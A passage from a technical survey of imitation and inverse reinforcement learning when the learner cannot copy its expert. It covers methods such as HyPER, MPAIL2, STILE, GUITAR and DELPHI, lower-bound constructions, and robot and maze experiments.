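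Pessimism suits a learner less well when it cannot copy the expert. Wu and colleagues warn that such a learner may need a different route to the same goal, and that pessimistic estimates make it less likely to look for one.

### Practising in a learned model

Ren and colleagues call their approach *hybrid* inverse reinforcement learning because the learner trains on both its own data and the expert's. HyPE, their simpler algorithm, uses both to estimate Q, much as expert replay does. HyPER uses both to learn a model of the environment. It then improves its policy inside the model, where it can start from any of the expert's states because resetting a model takes no real interaction. The learner needs real practice only to collect data for the model and the reward.

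Ren and colleagues found that HyPE and HyPER earned higher rewards than FILTER and the other methods they tested on four simulated walking and running tasks with 64 demonstrations. HyPER, which uses a model, practised for only 150,000 steps, while HyPE and the other methods without a model practised for 1 million. In the large mazes, HyPE did worse than cloning unless it could also reset the real environment. Without such resets, HyPER still did better than cloning, and it needed about a tenth as much practice to match cloning as HyPE did with resets.

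The model needs enough data of its own. With only 5 demonstrations on the walking and running tasks, HyPER did rather poorly, while HyPE still learned faster than the other model-free methods. For the mazes, Ren and colleagues pretrained the model on 80,000 recorded transitions because smaller samples barely covered parts of the maze.

### From simulators to real robots

The experiments from 2023 and 2024 all took place in simulation. Xu and colleagues have since reduced the amount of practice, also in simulation, by pretraining the reward as well as the policy. In *Online World Modeling Enables Real-World Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observation*, Han, Nemekhbold and colleagues (2026) brought inverse reinforcement learning to real robot arms, without pretraining or a simulator. Their method, MPAIL2, learns from observations of the demonstrations, without access to the expert's actions.

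Like HyPER, MPAIL2 learns a model of the environment, but it also uses the model to plan while the robot is acting. It samples possible sequences of actions, predicts where each would lead and scores the results with the learned reward and value. Early in training, when the reward was still changing quickly, the robot succeeded about 30 percentage points more often when it followed the planner than when it followed the policy alone. After the reward settled, the policy did better than the planner.

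The table shows average success rates on three real tasks, with three training runs and 50 trials per task. For the learners that practise, it uses the best checkpoint from each run.

| Method | Pushing a block | Pick-and-place | Putting a mug on a plate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MPAIL2 | 100% | 82% | 55% |
| MPAIL2 without planning | 64% | 16% | 4% |
| Behaviour cloning, with the expert's actions | 94% | 12% | 34% |
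| Reinforcement learning, with rewards and the expert's actions | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Pick-and-place took under 40 minutes, including resets and computation. After missing a grasp, the cloned policy tended to continue the demonstrated motion. MPAIL2 did the same at first, but after about 10 minutes of practice it learned to retry the grasp.

The zeros for reinforcement learning are harder to interpret, because Han and colleagues gave that baseline the same amount of practice as MPAIL2 and did not train it to convergence. The method can work on a real arm. The baseline used the software from SERL, in which a robot arm learned to insert a circuit board after 20 minutes of training.

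Practice on one task can also reduce the practice needed for the next. A robot learned to push a block in a new direction in 140 episodes (50 minutes) from scratch, and in 60 episodes (20 minutes) when it started from what it had learned in the original direction. It succeeded about 90% of the time either way. For pick-and-place in a new direction, starting from earlier learning raised the best success rate from 53% to 94%.

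MPAIL2 still needs an operator to put the objects back between episodes and choose the best checkpoint afterwards. At the final checkpoint, the robot pushed the block successfully only 62% of the time, compared with 94% for cloning, and there is no reliable rule yet for when to stop training. MPAIL2 also doesn't make practice safe by itself. The robot practised in a restricted workspace, which limited the harm its mistakes could do.

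## Can expert feedback replace exploration when the learner cannot copy the expert?

An expert who answers questions could greatly reduce the practice a learner needs by showing it where to go. AggreVaTe guarantees this reduction only when the policy class Π contains the expert's policy. More expert data or a better algorithm might conceivably remove that condition.

### More recordings are not what is missing

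STILE, the tournament algorithm from Espinosa-Dice and colleagues, needs few recordings even when the learner cannot copy the expert. It compares two policies using a *witness function*, which assigns +1 to every state-action pair that the first policy produces more often than the second, and −1 to the rest.

Suppose two policies are alike except that the first drives in the left lane 70% of the time and the second 40%. Their witness is +1 in the left lane and −1 in the right, so it averages 0.4 under the first policy and −0.2 under the second. If the expert was in the left lane in 60% of the recordings, the witness averages 0.2 over the recordings. The first policy's average differs from this by 0.2 and the second's by 0.4, so the first policy wins.

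With a larger class, STILE puts the witnesses for all pairs into a set 𝓕 and chooses

$$\hat\pi=\arg\min_{\pi\in\Pi}\;\max_{f\in\mathcal F}\Big[\mathbb E_{(s,a)\sim\pi}f(s,a)-\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}f(s_i,a_i)\Big]$$

where the sum runs over the N recorded state-action pairs. A policy's score is its worst mismatch with the recordings on any witness. It matters that 𝓕 is limited. If STILE allowed every function with values between −1 and 1, one of them would give −1 to exactly the recorded pairs and +1 to everything else, and in a large state space almost any policy would look completely unlike the expert. But 𝓕 has at most |Π|² members, so a modest number of recordings can estimate all their averages at once.

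With its constants, the guarantee is

$$\text{imitation gap}\;\le\;3T\,\Delta_\Pi+4T\sqrt{\log(|\Pi|^2/\delta)\,/\,N}$$

The factor of 3 comes from the triangle inequality. Let π° be the policy in Π closest to the expert, at distance Δ_Π. Without sampling error, π° scores at most Δ_Π, so the winner does too. On the witness for the winner and π°, both policies are therefore within Δ_Π of the expert, and so within 2Δ_Π of each other. That witness measures the full distance between them, and π° is Δ_Π from the expert, so the winner is at most 3Δ_Π from the expert.

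For a class of 2⁴⁰ policies, about 1.1 trillion, and δ = 1%, some 96,000 recorded pairs reduce the second term to 10% of the maximum total reward. At ten decisions a second, that is less than three hours of driving. (The analysis treats the pairs as independent samples, so real drives, where one moment resembles the next, would need more.)

The tournament is infeasible at this size, though, because its 6 × 10²³ pairings would take 19 million years at a billion per second. A learner that didn't know the dynamics would also have to run the policies to see where they go, which is the exploration it was trying to avoid.

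### Advice that only the expert can follow

Answers from an expert may not make up for not knowing the dynamics, because the expert's Q-values describe what happens if the expert, rather than the learner, takes over after the next action.

*Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning* describes how AggreVaTe can fail when the learner cannot copy the expert. In its example, a car can reach a goal by a short road along a narrow ridge with cliffs on both sides, or by a longer road with no cliffs. The expert takes the ridge. No policy in Π can stay on the ridge, but some can drive the longer road safely. AggreVaTe still favours policies that head for the ridge, because it is the better choice for the expert, and the car eventually falls off.

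DAgger has a different problem, because a learner that is scored only on agreement with the expert may do best by driving off a cliff immediately. Once the car has gone over the edge, the expert may just keep the wheel straight, which is very easy to predict.

Li and Zhang (2023), in *Agnostic Interactive Imitation Learning*, illustrate the problem with a skiing example in which the learner has only two policies. The expert skis a fast run and loses no points. The first policy takes an easy slope and loses 1 point in total. The second starts down the fast run, fails at the next turn and loses 1 point at every remaining step, for a total of 99 points over H = 100 steps.

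The two policies choose differently only at the top, where the expert's Q-value is 1 point higher for the fast run because the expert would ski the rest of it perfectly. The second policy therefore scores better in every round, whichever policy collected the data, and every no-regret method converges to it. Counting wrong actions instead of using Q-values gives the same result.

If the learner can see its rewards, it can avoid this mistake by trying each policy once, but this is impractical when Π contains a trillion policies. Li and Zhang leave open how to design an algorithm that reliably finds the best policy in Π. They believe that without further assumptions about the expert, the problem may be as hard as reinforcement learning without an expert.

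### A town with one shortcut

Jia and colleagues show that in the worst case, an expert's answers barely narrow the search. Their proof uses a family of tasks built on a binary tree, and Li gives the same construction. With H = 41, such a task is like driving through a very large town.

At each of the first 39 steps, the car turns left or right at a junction. Every sequence of 39 turns leads to a different street, so the car can end up on any of 2³⁹ (about 550 billion) streets. None of these turns earns a reward.

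One of the streets is a shortcut. From there, one turn earns 1 point and the other earns none, and either turn leads to a dead end. On every other street, neither turn earns any points, and both take the car to a final junction drawn at random from about 2.2 trillion. At each final junction, one turn earns 1 point and the other earns none.

Two secrets define a particular town. The first, b, is the list of 40 turns that leads to the shortcut and ends with the rewarded turn. The second, f*, is the table of correct turns at the final junctions. In the hard case, coin tosses decide b and every entry in f*.

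The expert knows both secrets and always earns 1 point. The learner's class Π has 2⁴⁰ policies, one for each possible list of 40 turns. Each policy follows its list and then turns left at whichever final junction it reaches. None of them can copy the expert, whose last turn depends on the junction. But the policy π_b, which follows b, takes the shortcut and also earns 1 point. Almost all the others arrive at a random final junction, where turning left is correct about half the time, so they earn about 0.5 points on average.

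The learner knows how the town works, except for b and f*. It may ask the expert for the Q-value of any turn in any place, and use a simulator to find where any turn leads and what reward it gives. It must return a policy, not necessarily from Π, that earns at least 0.75 reward on average.

| Where the learner asks | The expert's Q-value |
|---|---|
| Steps 1–39 | 1 for both turns |
| Step 40, ordinary street | 1 for both turns |
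| Step 40, the shortcut | 1 for the paying turn, 0 for the other |
| Step 41, final junction | 1 for the correct turn, 0 for the other |
| Step 41, dead end | 0 for both turns |

Any feedback the expert can give during the first 39 steps is useless. Whichever way the car turns, the expert could still earn the full point, either by taking the shortcut or by choosing correctly at the final junction. The Q-values for those steps are therefore all 1, and the learner can't use them to find the shortcut.

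The simulator doesn't help there either. The learner already knows where each early turn leads and that it pays nothing.

### Two ways to reach 0.75

The learner can look for the shortcut and return π_b. It can check a street by asking the simulator about either turn, because only the shortcut leads to the dead end. With 2³⁹ streets and no hints, the search takes about 2.7 × 10¹¹ checks on average. The expert is even less help, because only the question about the wrong turn on the shortcut reveals anything about b. That is one of 2⁴⁰ possible questions at step 40, so finding it takes about 5.5 × 10¹¹ questions on average. A person answering one question a second would need about 17,000 years.

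Alternatively, the learner can ignore the shortcut and learn f*. Each query to the simulator or the expert reveals the correct turn at one final junction and nothing about any other. Guessing is right half the time, so the learner must learn about half of the table, or 1.1 trillion entries, to reach 0.75.

More generally, for any C up to about 2^H, there is a class of C policies for which every algorithm that gets within 1/4 of the expert's reward needs on the order of C queries to either the simulator or the expert. Smaller classes use the same town with fewer possible lists b. With a hundred policies, the learner has at most a hundred places to look, so the bound is only on the order of a hundred queries. The bound grows exponentially in H only when the number of policies does.

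Jia and colleagues call this theorem informal and give a proof sketch that leaves out the formal information-theoretic argument. Li also gives a sketch and says a formal proof could follow the one for another theorem in the thesis. The core of the argument is a search for one marked item among C items, with no clues, so the missing details seem unlikely to change the conclusion.

Whether 2.7 × 10¹¹ queries are practical depends on who or what answers them. A simulator that checks a million streets a second would find the shortcut in about three days. But each additional junction doubles the time, so ten more would raise it to about nine years.

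### What the expert's policy would have saved

If Π contained the expert's policy, the order of AggreVaTe's bound would be

$$\frac{H^2}{\varepsilon^2}\log|\Pi| \;=\; \frac{41^2}{(1/4)^2}\times\log 2^{40}\;\approx\;750{,}000 \text{ episodes,}$$

ignoring constants and δ, with twice as many Q-value requests because there are two turns to ask about. (The version that Jia and colleagues state has an extra factor of A², which makes it about 3 million.) Doubling H to 82 and enlarging the class to match would multiply the 750,000 by about eight. It would multiply the search for the shortcut by about two trillion.

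This comparison is between two classes of the same size, not two ways of learning the same town. To guarantee that Π contains the expert's policy in *this* town, we would need to include a policy for every possible table f*. There are 2 to the power of 2.2 trillion such tables. The natural logarithm of that number is about 1.5 trillion, so AggreVaTe's bound would no longer be small. Adding only the right policy to Π would require already knowing f*.

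Learning is hard in the town because the expert knows far more than the learner's class can represent, and the one simple policy that does equally well is hidden. The 750,000 figure shows how much easier learning is when a class of a trillion policies includes the expert's.

A learner with no expert could always run every policy in Π a few times and keep the best, which takes a number of episodes proportional to the size of Π. In the town, the bound with an expert is also proportional to the size of Π, so the expert's answers reduce the number of episodes by at most a modest factor. Other standard approaches do no better there. One tries random sequences of actions and reuses the results to estimate the value of every policy, but it needs more episodes as the number of possible sequences grows. Another learns about every state separately. The town has trillions of possible sequences and trillions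 of states.

### Spanning capacity

The size of Π is a crude measure of how much a learner may have to explore, because many policies can lead to the same few places. Jia and colleagues introduced a better one, the *spanning capacity*:

$$\mathfrak C(\Pi)=\max_{h}\;\max_{M}\;\Big|\big\{(s,a):\text{ some }\pi\in\Pi\text{ reaches }(s,a)\text{ at step }h\text{ of }M\big\}\Big|$$

M ranges over all environments with no randomness. For a given class, the quantity is the largest number of different state-action pairs that its policies can reach at a single step in any one of these environments. It can't exceed the number of policies, since each policy reaches one pair per step, or A^H, the number of possible action sequences.

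In the town, each list of 40 turns leads to a different combination of street and turn at step 40, so the spanning capacity is 2⁴⁰, the same as the size of the class. Spanning capacity can also be far smaller than the class. Suppose there are a million possible states at each of 41 steps, and each policy turns left everywhere except in one state of its own. That gives 41 million policies, but their spanning capacity is only 42. Most never reach their special state, so they follow the all-left route, and the rest turn right exactly once. A learner can find a near-best policy in this class in a number of episodes that grows only as H³, however many states there are.

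Jia and colleagues prove that when a learner has a simulator but no expert, the spanning capacity determines how many queries it needs in the worst case, up to powers of H and a factor of log|Π|. With ordinary episodes, the spanning capacity is still a lower bound on the number of episodes needed, but they construct a policy class with bounded spanning capacity that takes more than polynomially many episodes to learn.

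Expert feedback eliminates the dependence on spanning capacity when the expert's policy is in Π, but the lower bound shows that it does not when the policy is outside Π.

Very simple policy classes can have a very large spanning capacity. Suppose each policy turns right if a junction's number is at least some threshold, and left otherwise. A designer can number the junctions so that a drive works like a binary search, with the middle number at the first junction and the middle of the remaining range at the next. Policies with different thresholds then end up on different streets. With K thresholds, where K is a power of two, the spanning capacity is the smaller of K and 2^H. The class of policies that compare a weighted sum of two measurements with a cut-off allows unlimited thresholds, so it reaches the full 2^H.

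Any neural network that can represent such rules has at least this spanning capacity, so practical policy classes will generally have a huge one. But the definition takes the worst environment anyone could design. A high spanning capacity therefore means that some town would be very hard for the class, though the town the car has to cross may not be.

### Which way does the expert turn when it doesn't matter?

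In the town, π_b earns as much as the expert, so the smallest gap of any policy in Π is zero. Finding a policy with a gap below 1/4 still takes exponentially many queries. With fewer queries, the learner therefore has no guarantee that its final gap will be within a small ε of the smallest gap in Π, even when some policy it can represent does as well as the expert.

Jia and colleagues extend the bound to experts who give action labels, arguing that Q-values already reveal the labels. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues extend it further, to recorded demonstrations. Both extensions need a condition that neither paper states, because Q-values don't always determine the expert's action. In the first 39 steps, both turns have a Q-value of 1, so the Q-values don't reveal which turn the expert takes, but a label or a recording does.

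If the expert always heads for the shortcut, one demonstration reveals all 40 turns of b, which is enough for behaviour cloning to solve the task. The bound for labels and demonstrations holds only if the expert breaks ties independently of b, for example by always turning left. Each demonstration then shows the same left turns followed by the correct turn at one random final junction, which reveals one of the 2.2 trillion entries of f*.

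This also affects Li's remark that the expert and the best policy in Π disagree only in states that the best policy never visits. The remark is true of the expert who heads for the shortcut, whose demonstrations reveal the answer. But an expert who always turns left disagrees with π_b at the first right turn in b. The distinction doesn't matter for Q-values, which are the same for both experts.

### What happens to the existing guarantees

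AggreVaTe's general bound on the gap, H(ε_class + ε_regret), remains true in the town but promises almost nothing.

Until it finds the shortcut, the learner keeps reaching random final junctions. Every policy in Π, including π_b, turns left there, so every policy is wrong about half the time. Averaged over 41 steps, this error makes ε_class about 1/82. Multiplying ε_class by H allows a gap of 0.5, which is what a policy chosen at random would give. π_b never visits those junctions when it chooses the actions, but AggreVaTe scores it on the states that other policies reached. All the policies therefore look equally good, and the learner has no reason to prefer π_b.

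Li and Zhang point out that this term depends on what happens during the run, and that there is usually no good way to control it. It is small if some policy in Π agrees with the expert nearly everywhere the learner might go, but no policy does so in the town.

STILE would also fail, even with unlimited recordings and processor time. If the expert breaks ties by turning left, the policy in Π that always turns left matches it perfectly for 40 steps and at about half of the final junctions. π_b leaves the expert's route at its first right turn and never returns. STILE selects the always-left policy because it behaves more like the expert, and that policy scores about 0.5. STILE's guarantee permits this, because the term 3TΔ_Π is about 3 points here and an episode is worth at most 1.

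This complicates Espinosa-Dice and colleagues' conclusion. They take STILE as evidence that imitation without realizability is possible with few expert samples, and the lower bound as evidence that it is impossible with feasible computation. But STILE is designed to make the learner resemble the expert, while the lower bound concerns earning nearly the same reward as the expert. In the town, these two goals lead to opposite choices.

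Another difference is that STILE knows the dynamics and the learner in the lower bound does not. A learner that knew the town's dynamics could look up which street leads to the dead end, and would then need only a single query about the reward to choose the last turn correctly.

### An expert can be too good to learn from

The town is an extreme case, partly because nothing about one street gives any clue to the next. Real streets that look alike usually lead to similar places, and an algorithm can exploit that kind of structure. *Inverse Q-Learning Done Right* (2025) presents an algorithm that gets as close to the expert as desired without realizability when a weighted sum of known features gives the action values of certain policies.

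The expert is the other extreme feature. It can recover from every turn, so the learner can infer nothing from its Q-values. Suppose the learner could instead question an expert that follows b but, like the learner, always turns left at a final junction. After a wrong turn, this expert would end up at a random junction and earn only about 0.5. Its Q-value would be 1 for the turn towards the shortcut and about 0.5 for the other, and on the shortcut itself the values would be 1 and 0. At each step, the learner could ask for the Q-value of one turn, take that turn if the value is 1, and otherwise take the other. It would know all of b after 40 questions.

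Both experts could earn the full point, so they would look equally good if judged by their results. The second is a far better teacher because its answers account for what the learner can do, much like those of the restricted expert Nguyen and colleagues used in CARLA.

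## Which assumptions make learning from an expert one cannot copy affordable?

Most tasks have more structure than the town in the lower bound. The results that make learning practical rely on assumptions about how well the learner's policies can improve on one another, the shape of the expert's value function, or how often the learner has to disagree with the expert.

### Policy completeness

A learner that can't match its expert may still be able to keep improving its own policy. *Policy completeness* is a condition on the policy class Π that doesn't involve the expert. It requires that, for every policy in Π and every step, Π also contains a policy that takes the best possible action in every state at that step, given that the original policy controls the rest of the episode.

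Exact completeness is a strong assumption. It implies that Π contains an optimal policy, as Krishnamurthy, Li and Sekhari (2025) point out in *The Role of Environment Access in Agnostic Reinforcement Learning*. The expert could still be outside Π, either because it isn't optimal or because it is a different optimal policy. But a car that can't read an officer's signals probably has no optimal policy in its class, so it matters how badly completeness fails.

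Espinosa-Dice and colleagues measure the failure with the *advantage*, A = Q − V. This is how much the learner gains by taking a particular action now and then following its policy π, compared with following π straight away. Their *reward-agnostic policy completeness error* is

$$\varepsilon_\Pi=\max_{\pi\in\Pi,\;r\in\mathcal R}\Big\{\mathbb E_{s\sim\rho_E}\big[\max_a A_r^{\pi}(s,a)\big]-\max_{\pi'\in\Pi}\mathbb E_{s\sim\rho_E,\,a\sim\pi'}\big[A_r^{\pi}(s,a)\big]\Big\}$$

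where ρ_E is the distribution of states in the expert's recordings and ℛ is the set of candidate rewards. The first term inside the braces is the gain available to a learner that could pick the best action in every state separately. The second is the largest gain that any policy in Π can achieve. The error lies between 0 and H.

Suppose an officer stands at one junction on a 100-step route and waves the expert through on half of the expert's visits. The car can't detect the wave, so it has to do the same thing on every visit. Waiting after a wave loses 0.1 points, and going without one loses 50. The car's best single choice is therefore to wait, which scores an average of 0.05 points per visit below the ideal. Averaged over the 100 steps, this makes ε_Π 0.0005, even though the car's action differs from the expert's on half the visits.

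The maximum over r makes the measure stricter. Inverse reinforcement learning trains on a reward that changes every round, and one candidate reward might subtract 10 points for waiting instead of 0.1, which would raise ε_Π a hundredfold.

In the town, ε_Π depends on which way the expert turns when it doesn't matter. This example assumes that the true reward is the only candidate. If the expert heads for the shortcut, its recordings contain no final junctions, and ε_Π is zero even though Π doesn't contain the expert's policy. If the expert always turns left, it ends each episode at a random final junction, where every policy in Π is wrong half the time. Averaged over 41 steps, that error makes ε_Π about 1/82.

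### GUITAR step by step

GUITAR (Guiding Imitaters with Arbitrary Resets), the algorithm that Espinosa-Dice and colleagues propose, is a form of inverse reinforcement learning that confines its search to places where some earlier policy has already been. Each round has two steps:

1. A no-regret method called online mirror descent adjusts the reward, moving it towards one under which the expert outscores the learner's earlier policies.
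2. *Policy search by dynamic programming* (PSDP), an algorithm from 2003, trains a policy on that reward. Like MMDP, it starts the learner in recorded states and works backwards from the last step. At each step, it finds the policy in Π that acts best there on average, given the policies already chosen for the later steps.

After n rounds, the learner keeps the policy with the lowest validation error, although the guarantee is for the average of all n policies.

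The analysis of MMDP assumed that Π contained the expert's policy. GUITAR's doesn't, because it uses the performance difference lemma with the roles of expert and learner exchanged:

$$J_r(\pi_E)-J_r(\pi)=\sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathbb E_{s_h,a_h\sim\pi_E}\big[A_r^{\pi}(s_h,a_h)\big]$$

The states now come from the expert and the values come from the learner. AggreVaTe went wrong on the ridge road because the expert's Q-values measured how well each action turns out if the expert drives afterward. Here the learner tries an action and then keeps driving, so the values depend on its own driving.

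The rest of the argument is short. The expert's action can't have a larger advantage than the best action, so each term in the sum is at most the average of max A. By the definition of ε_Π, this exceeds what Π can achieve by at most ε_Π. PSDP stops only when no policy in Π can gain more than Hε, where ε is the accuracy of its search. Adding this up over H steps, and allowing for the regret of the reward updates, gives

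$$J(\pi_E)-J(\bar\pi)\;\le\;H\varepsilon_\Pi+H^2\varepsilon+H\sqrt{\frac{\ln|\mathcal R|}{n}}$$

### How small do the errors have to be?

More interaction reduces the second and third terms. Practising more within each round makes the search more accurate, and running more rounds reduces the regret. Neither affects ε_Π, which depends on the environment, the two classes and the states where practice starts.

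Espinosa-Dice and colleagues suggest setting ε = 1/H, which makes the second term grow only linearly with H. With H = 100 and rewards between 0 and 1 at each step, that term is 100² × 0.01 = 100 points. An episode's total reward can't exceed 100 points, so the guarantee would hold for any policy. They also call a class approximately complete when ε_Π is bounded by a constant, but a constant of 1 makes the first term 100 as well.

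A useful guarantee needs much smaller errors. The table shows what it takes to bring each term down to 5 points, assuming a million candidate rewards.

| Term | Requirement for 5 points | How to reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Hε_Π | ε_Π = 0.05 | Change the policy class, the reward class or the starting states |
| H²ε | ε = 0.0005 | Search more accurately in each round |
| H√(ln\|ℛ\|/n) | n ≈ 5,500 rounds | Run more rounds |

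Together these still allow a gap of 15 points. The bound also assumes unlimited recordings. With only N recorded state-action pairs, it gains another term of order H√(ln(|ℛ|/δ)/N). Keeping that term to 5 points as well takes about 7,400 pairs if δ is 1%.

Nobody can check ε_Π for a neural network, since it is a maximum over every policy and every reward. A bigger network may not reduce ε_Π, because each policy it adds to Π is both a possible improvement on other policies and another policy that Π must be able to improve on.

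### Where should practice start?

The expert's recordings cover only the ridge road. A car that practises from those states learns that it falls off the ridge, but it never practises on the longer, safer road. When PSDP trains the policy for the junction between the two roads, the policies it has already trained for later steps have no practice on the safe road, so that road may look as bad as the ridge.

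Espinosa-Dice and colleagues conclude that practice should start in states that π\*, the best policy available to the learner, would visit. They define π\* as the policy in Π with the smallest gap to the expert under the worst reward in ℛ. π\* isn't known in advance, but there may be *offline data* from a similar policy, such as clumsy demonstrations on the same kind of robot or recordings of a robot playing with objects. GUITAR can start practice from states in this data as well as from the expert's states, while still learning the reward from the expert alone.

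How useful such data are depends on a *coverage coefficient*,

$$C_B=\max_s\frac{d^{\pi^\star}(s)}{d^{\pi_B}(s)}$$

where d is how often a policy visits state s and π_B is the policy that produced the offline data. If π\* spends 10% of its time on a bridge and the offline data only 2%, C_B is at least 5. If the data never include the bridge, C_B is infinite. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues describe it as an exchange rate between offline data and data from π\* itself.

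According to their bound, the rate has to be very good. Using M offline pairs multiplies the misspecification term by C_B, and in return the sampling error depends on N + M pairs instead of N. With c = ln(|Π||ℛ|/δ), the offline data help when

$$C_B\Big(1+\sqrt{\tfrac{c}{N+M}}\Big)\;<\;1+\sqrt{\tfrac{c}{N}}$$

For a trillion policies, a million rewards and δ = 1%, c is about 46. Offline data, however plentiful, can then help a learner with 100 expert pairs only if C_B is at most 1.68. With 7,400 pairs, the limit falls to 1.08. For the bridge, where C_B is 5, the data would help only a learner with one or two expert pairs.

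This condition is sufficient but not necessary, so data with worse coverage may still help. The exact threshold is also not very meaningful, because the proof adds the averages over the two data sets without weighting them by size. Switching from the expert's states to those of π\* in the proof also adds a term that grows with the difference between the two. That term is largest when the learner has to take a completely different route, which is where offline data should matter most. The experiments support the idea better than the bound does.

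### Blocked mazes and changed bodies

Espinosa-Dice and colleagues compared GUITAR with two other inverse reinforcement learning methods that differed from it only in where practice began. MM started from the normal starting state, and FILTER started from the expert's states. They also trained policies by behaviour cloning on the expert's data, with and without the offline data. The practical version of GUITAR replaced PSDP with standard reinforcement learning algorithms, so the experiments test the choice of starting states more than the algorithm in the theorem.

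In the first task, a simulated four-legged robot had to get through a small maze. The expert took the top corridor and earned a reward of 1. A barrier blocked the learner from that corridor, so its best option was the bottom one, which gave a reward of 0.9. Over ten runs per method, GUITAR was the only interactive method that solved the maze.

The learner had help from 100,000 offline pairs, which came from an agent that had already learned the bottom route by reinforcement learning. It also helped that the classifier producing the reward received only the robot's horizontal position, so it could not distinguish the two corridors. With the full position, the classifier could have penalised the learner for being in the bottom corridor at all. Choosing that input required knowing in advance which differences from the expert were harmless.

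The second task used a similar maze without the barrier, but each episode ended after 50 steps, before the learner could reach the second half. GUITAR learned faster than FILTER over five runs, but by a smaller margin than in the blocked maze. The offline data came from runs of the expert's own policy, cut off at the time limit, so this experiment mainly shows that it is wasteful to practise in places the learner can't reach.

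In the third, the learner had a different body from the expert. The simulated humanoid's right thigh was 50% larger, and its hips and left knee had different ranges of motion. A four-legged robot had leg segments 38% larger. FILTER couldn't run because the new body can't be put into the poses recorded from the old one. GUITAR, which started from states recorded on the new body, learned faster than MM over five runs, and behaviour cloning did poorly.

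All three main experiments used offline data from an *optimal* policy for the learner's situation, and anyone who has that policy has already solved the task. The practical case for GUITAR depends on it working with imperfect data, which Espinosa-Dice and colleagues test only in an appendix. The offline data in those tests came from the expert's policy, with random actions replacing 25% of its actions for the four-legged Ant and 5% for Hopper and Humanoid. The learner had less than one full episode of expert data and no resets, so a cloned policy moved it to its starting points. GUITAR helped where the cloned policy was good, which it was not on Humanoid. The appendix describes no mismatch between expert and learner in these runs, so the combination GUITAR is meant for, imperfect data and an expert the learner can't copy, remains untested.

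Another appendix suggests that coverage isn't all that matters. In two large mazes, again without a mismatch, starting from the expert's shorter recordings (under 500 steps) worked as well as starting from all of them, while starting from the longer ones failed. The shorter recordings were concentrated near the goals, but Espinosa-Dice and colleagues leave open what makes some states better starting points than others.

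### Neither good starting states nor completeness is enough

PSDP has an older guarantee for learners that observe the true reward. It needs a number of episodes polynomial in H if Π is complete and practice starts from states that cover every state its policies might reach. Krishnamurthy and colleagues proved lower bounds showing that, in general, neither condition can be dropped for deterministic algorithms that return a policy from Π.

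Suppose first that Π is complete but the learner is given no starting states. Krishnamurthy and colleagues build tasks in which the learner must follow a hidden list of turns, and each place looks different on every visit. A place on the right route has 2^H possible appearances, and a place off it has 2^(2H). The learner can query a simulator at any state, but at H = 20 there are about a million wrong-route states for every right-route one. Its queries therefore almost always land on wrong-route states, and it needs exponentially many of them. A good set of starting states exists, but the learner can't find it. In imitation learning, the expert's recordings can supply such a set.

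The second construction gives the learner good starting states, but Π isn't complete. It adds decoys, which are places that no policy can reach from the normal start. Practice starts on the right route a quarter of the time, at a decoy a quarter of the time, and elsewhere off the route the rest of the time. A learner that follows the correct list gets a reward of 1 on the right route, 0 from a decoy and the result of a coin toss elsewhere, for an average of 0.5. If it gets only the last turn wrong, the reward is 0 on the right route and 1 from a decoy, so the average is still 0.5. Every other list ends in a coin toss, which also averages 0.5. The learner therefore can't identify the correct list by practicing from these states. It can only try lists from the normal start, and there are about 1.1 trillion lists of 40 turns.

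Krishnamurthy and colleagues call unreachable starting states "somewhat unnatural". Such states seem quite natural for a learner that can't copy its expert, since the expert's recordings may include many states the learner can't reach.

In the decoy construction, Π doesn't contain an optimal policy. When Π does contain one, the general question is open, but PSDP can still fail in only two steps. In one example, the right choice at the second step looks only slightly better than the wrong one when averaged over the starting states, so sampling error can make PSDP choose the wrong one. Given that mistake, the wrong first step looks better too, because one of the starting states is unreachable in a real episode. The resulting policy is about 1 point worse than the best policy in Π. Even without unreachable states, the interaction PSDP needs in the worst case is still exponential in H.

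| What the learner has | Π is complete | Π contains an optimal policy | No condition on Π |
|---|---|---|---|
| A simulator for any state, but no supplied starting states | Exponential | Exponential | Exponential |
| Starting states with good coverage | Polynomial | Unknown | Exponential |
| The same, and it can return to any state it has visited | Polynomial | Polynomial for Block MDPs | Polynomial for Block MDPs |

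The last row is the encouraging one because a learner that can return to exactly the same place can try both turns there, see which one leads to reward, and so tell the right route from the decoys. Krishnamurthy and colleagues turn this into an algorithm for *Block MDPs*, tasks with a small number of underlying situations, each of which may look different on every visit. The algorithm builds a small model that predicts the value of every policy in Π. It needs no condition on Π, but its starting states must cover every possible transition, which is stricter than covering the places that policies in Π visit.

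None of these tasks includes an expert. In both constructions, an expert who followed the hidden list would reveal it in one demonstration. The results limit the search inside algorithms such as GUITAR and show why GUITAR's guarantee has to include ε_Π.

### A few questions about a simple value function

An expert whose behaviour is hard to represent may still have a simple value function. *A Few Expert Queries Suffices for Sample-Efficient RL with Resets* (Amortila, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) assumes that the expert's value in any state is a weighted sum of d features that the learner can compute, with unknown weights θ. The learner needs no policy class. It sees rewards, can ask a deterministic expert for its action in any state, and can return to the state it has just left.

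Their algorithm, DELPHI, relies on a consistency check. If the weights are right, then in every state there is an action, the expert's, for which the reward plus the value of the next state equals the value of the current state on average. DELPHI works as follows:

1. It picks the weights that promise the highest total reward among those that fit the expert's answers so far.
2. It runs episodes. In each state it tries every action many times, stepping back after each try, and then takes the action that best passes the check.
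3. If no action passes, the weights must be wrong. It asks the expert what to do in that state, measures the result and rules out all weights that don't fit.
4. If many episodes pass without a failure, it stops. The policy really earns what the weights promised, and that is at least about as much as the expert earns.

Each answer from the expert gives a linear equation that the earlier answers didn't imply. With d unknown weights and exact measurements, the expert therefore answers at most d + 1 questions. With sampling noise, the bound on questions is of order d log(B/ε), where B limits the size of the weights and ε is the target gap. The bound on practice is of order d²H⁵AB⁴/ε⁴ steps, where A is the number of actions.

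With 10 features, 100 steps, two actions and ε at a tenth of B, DELPHI's bound comes to about 23 questions and 2 × 10¹⁶ steps of practice, ignoring constants and minor factors. By a rough conversion that Amortila and colleagues give, AggreVaTe's guarantee would need some 10 million questions in the same setting. DELPHI saves the expert's time by using an enormous amount of simulation. At a million steps a second, it would take about 600 years, though a worst-case bound like this one may be very loose.

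The learner still needs to question the expert. Without an expert, it can need exponentially many samples, even if the value function is linear and a simulator can sample from any state. Amortila and colleagues also prove that any learner with a polynomial practice budget needs on the order of √d questions in the worst case, but they don't know whether the number required is closer to √d or d.

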